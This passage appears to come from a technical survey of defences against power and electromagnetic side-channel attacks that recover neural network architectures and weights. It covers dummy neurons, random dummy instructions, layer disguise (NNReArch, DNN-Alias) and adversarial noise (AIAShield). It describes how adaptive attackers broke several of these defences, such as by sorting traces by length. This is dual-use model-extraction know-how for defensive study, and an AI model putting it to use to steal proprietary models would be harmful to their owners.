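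Other methods of disguising an architecture have had similar results. According to Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023), in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, a tool called ObfuNAS made the attacker's copy only about 1% to 3% less accurate, and also lowered the original network's accuracy by about 1%. With another tool, NeurObfuscator, the attacker's copy was sometimes 2.5% more accurate than without the defence.

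### Making dummy work look real

Padding fails if the observer can tell dummy neurons from real ones. A program that checks a list before each neuron to see whether it is real would probably reveal which ones are dummies. *MACPruning*, a 2025 defence that protects the first layer's weights by randomly skipping multiplications for unimportant pixels, has a similar weakness.

In *Double Strike* (2026), Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues reconstructed this defence on a Cortex-M4 because its code was not public. Three types of multiplication differ in length and shape in the power trace: important ones, unimportant ones that the chip performs, and those it skips. By sorting the multiplications into these types, they recovered 96% of the important weights among the first eight of each neuron. An observer could also count the pixels from these patterns, since even a skipped multiplication is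 visible in the trace.

Dummy neurons also have to avoid values that reveal them as dummies. The simplest way to keep a dummy neuron from affecting the network's result is to have the next layer multiply its output by zero, but the chip may compute multiplications by zero faster or with less power. Code that skips such multiplications would leave out this dummy work altogether.

A better option is to copy a real neuron and split its outgoing weight between the two. If the next layer multiplied the original neuron's output by 0.8, it can multiply the two identical outputs by 0.5 and 0.3 and get the same sum. Both neurons then contribute to the sum, so an attacker who counts neurons can't tell that one is a copy. An attacker who recovered the weights could still notice that two neurons have the same incoming weights and merge them, so the weights would need a defence too. This argument is based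 on arithmetic rather than measurements.

The amount of dummy work should also stay the same at every inference, although random changes are useful for protecting weights. Suppose a layer has six real neurons and the program adds between zero and four dummies, with each number equally likely. Over 20 runs, there is a 99% chance that at least one has no dummies, so the lowest count would almost certainly be six.

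Random dummy instructions have a similar weakness. The Ibex core has a security mode that inserts one after every 0 to 16 real instructions. Some of these dummy instructions are divisions, which take 37 cycles. Narkthong and colleagues found that the traces fell into a few groups by length, and that selecting traces of similar length realigned many of them. They then recovered weights with 10,000 to 37,000 traces, compared with 150 to 670 when the mode was off. The dummy instructions made the multiplications take 37% longer, or 61% longer when the core inserted them twice as often.

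### Merging layers and disguising one as another

Merging two layers removes the boundary between them but may still reveal their sizes. A microcontroller could finish one neuron and immediately multiply its output by all its weights to the next layer. In the 6-5-5 network, the first two hidden layers would then appear as a sequence of 4 multiplications, an activation and 5 more multiplications, repeated six times and followed by five activations. An observer who recognised this pattern could still read the number of inputs (4) and the sizes of the two layers (6 and 5).

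*DNN-Alias* (2023) instead tries to make all layers look alike by splitting some into branches and adding others. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the best combination of these changes within a user-set limit on extra running time. In tests on 700 randomly generated networks running on Nvidia graphics processors, existing attacks could not accurately recover the original architectures. This result is encouraging but may not carry over to microcontrollers, whose traces are very different from those of graphics processors.

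Equalising layers can also be slow. *NeuroPlug* (2024), which studies attackers who watch an accelerator's memory, says that adding dummy accesses until every layer has the same number causes high overheads. It also notes that shuffling memory addresses does not change the number of accesses, just as shuffling multiplications does not change how many there are.

The most detailed test on an FPGA comes from Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*. They used the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, whose software divides each layer into blocks before running it. In the electromagnetic trace, a convolutional layer appears as M busy stretches of N spikes, with a pause after each stretch:

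duration = M × (N × width of a spike + length of a pause)

The number of spikes is the number of input channels divided by 16 and by the number of blocks along the channels. A layer with 256 input channels gives 16 spikes if the software keeps the channels in one block, but 8 if it divides them into two. A layer with 128 input channels in one block also gives 8. An attacker therefore has to work out the software's settings as well as the layer's sizes.

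The standard software uses the same settings for identical layers, so an attacker who has worked out one can quickly recognise the rest. NNReArch's balanced mode varies the settings. For VGG-19, this raised the number of candidates an attacker has to check from 62,559 to 169,712 and made the convolutions 3% slower. This is weak protection against an automated search, which at a thousand candidates a second would take about three minutes instead of one.

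The secure mode disguises some layers as others. A 3 by 3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 14 by 14 image needs 115.6 million multiplications, the same number as one with 128 of each on a 28 by 28 image. With suitable settings, the two produce similar busy stretches. Luo and colleagues also made the pauses match by adding about 0.35 milliseconds to each pause in the first layer. Disguising 8 of VGG-19's 16 convolutions made the convolutions 15% slower overall than with the standard software.

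The disguise doesn't change the number of convolutions, which is still 16, or the number of multiplications in each. Two of the disguised layers also look like convolutions whose output is twice as wide as their input. Luo and colleagues expect an attacker to assume that the output is as wide as the input or half as wide, so these two layers would look suspicious.

### Adding noise

Random noise can hide the peaks in a single trace, but an observer can reduce it by averaging repeated recordings. Takatoi and colleagues averaged 400 recordings for each trace, which reduces independent noise by a factor of 20. The noise would have to be 20 times as strong to offset this.

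Yan and colleagues therefore designed noise to mislead the classifier an attacker uses on the trace. Their system, AIAShield, protects an NVDLA accelerator from a delay sensor on the same FPGA. The defender first records traces of the accelerator and trains a classifier to stand in for the attacker's. An algorithm then calculates which small voltage changes would confuse that classifier most, and ring oscillators next to the accelerator switch on and off to produce them. In a second version, the defender searches for the worst network for the task and shapes the noise so that the attacker recovers that network instead.

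Yan and colleagues report that this noise caused more errors than random noise and also misled classifiers that the defender had not used to design it. However, cloud providers may reject ring oscillators, whether they belong to an attacker or a defender.

Another defence against sensors on a shared FPGA protects only weights. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026), in *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, recovered a 16-bit weight of LeNet with 20,000 to 50,000 power samples. Their defence made the attack eight times harder and added about 6% to the circuit's area.

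### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can stop the original attack and still fail once the attacker adapts to it. The published tests differ a lot in this respect:

| Defence | Secret | Attacker in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Fisher-Yates shuffling | Weights | Reads the order from the divisions | Broken |
| Ibex with dummy instructions | Weights | Sorts traces by length | Broken |
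| MACPruning | Weights | Recognises skipped multiplications | Broken |
| Random activation delays | Activation function | Profiles the delays | Broken |
| Protected Fisher-Yates shuffling | Weights | Searches all positions by correlation | Only the sign found |
| PermuteV | Weights | Uses ordinary correlation | Mostly held |
| DNN-Alias | Architecture | Uses existing attacks | Held |
| AIAShield | Architecture | Uses a classifier unknown to the defender | More errors |
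| NNReArch | Architecture | Knows the accelerator (calculation only) | More candidates |

The first four defences all failed against attacks designed for them. The results for the three architecture defences are harder to interpret. For NNReArch, Luo and colleagues assumed a well-informed attacker, but they counted candidates instead of trying to recover a protected network. The AIAShield test used an attacker who doesn't know the defender's classifier. An attacker who has trained on traces that already contain the noise would be a stronger test.

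Fixed padding depends less on what the attacker knows. If the dummy neurons look real, all networks with three hidden layers of up to 8 neurons each and the same number of inputs and outputs produce the same counts. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the padding works can't tell from those counts which of these networks is running.
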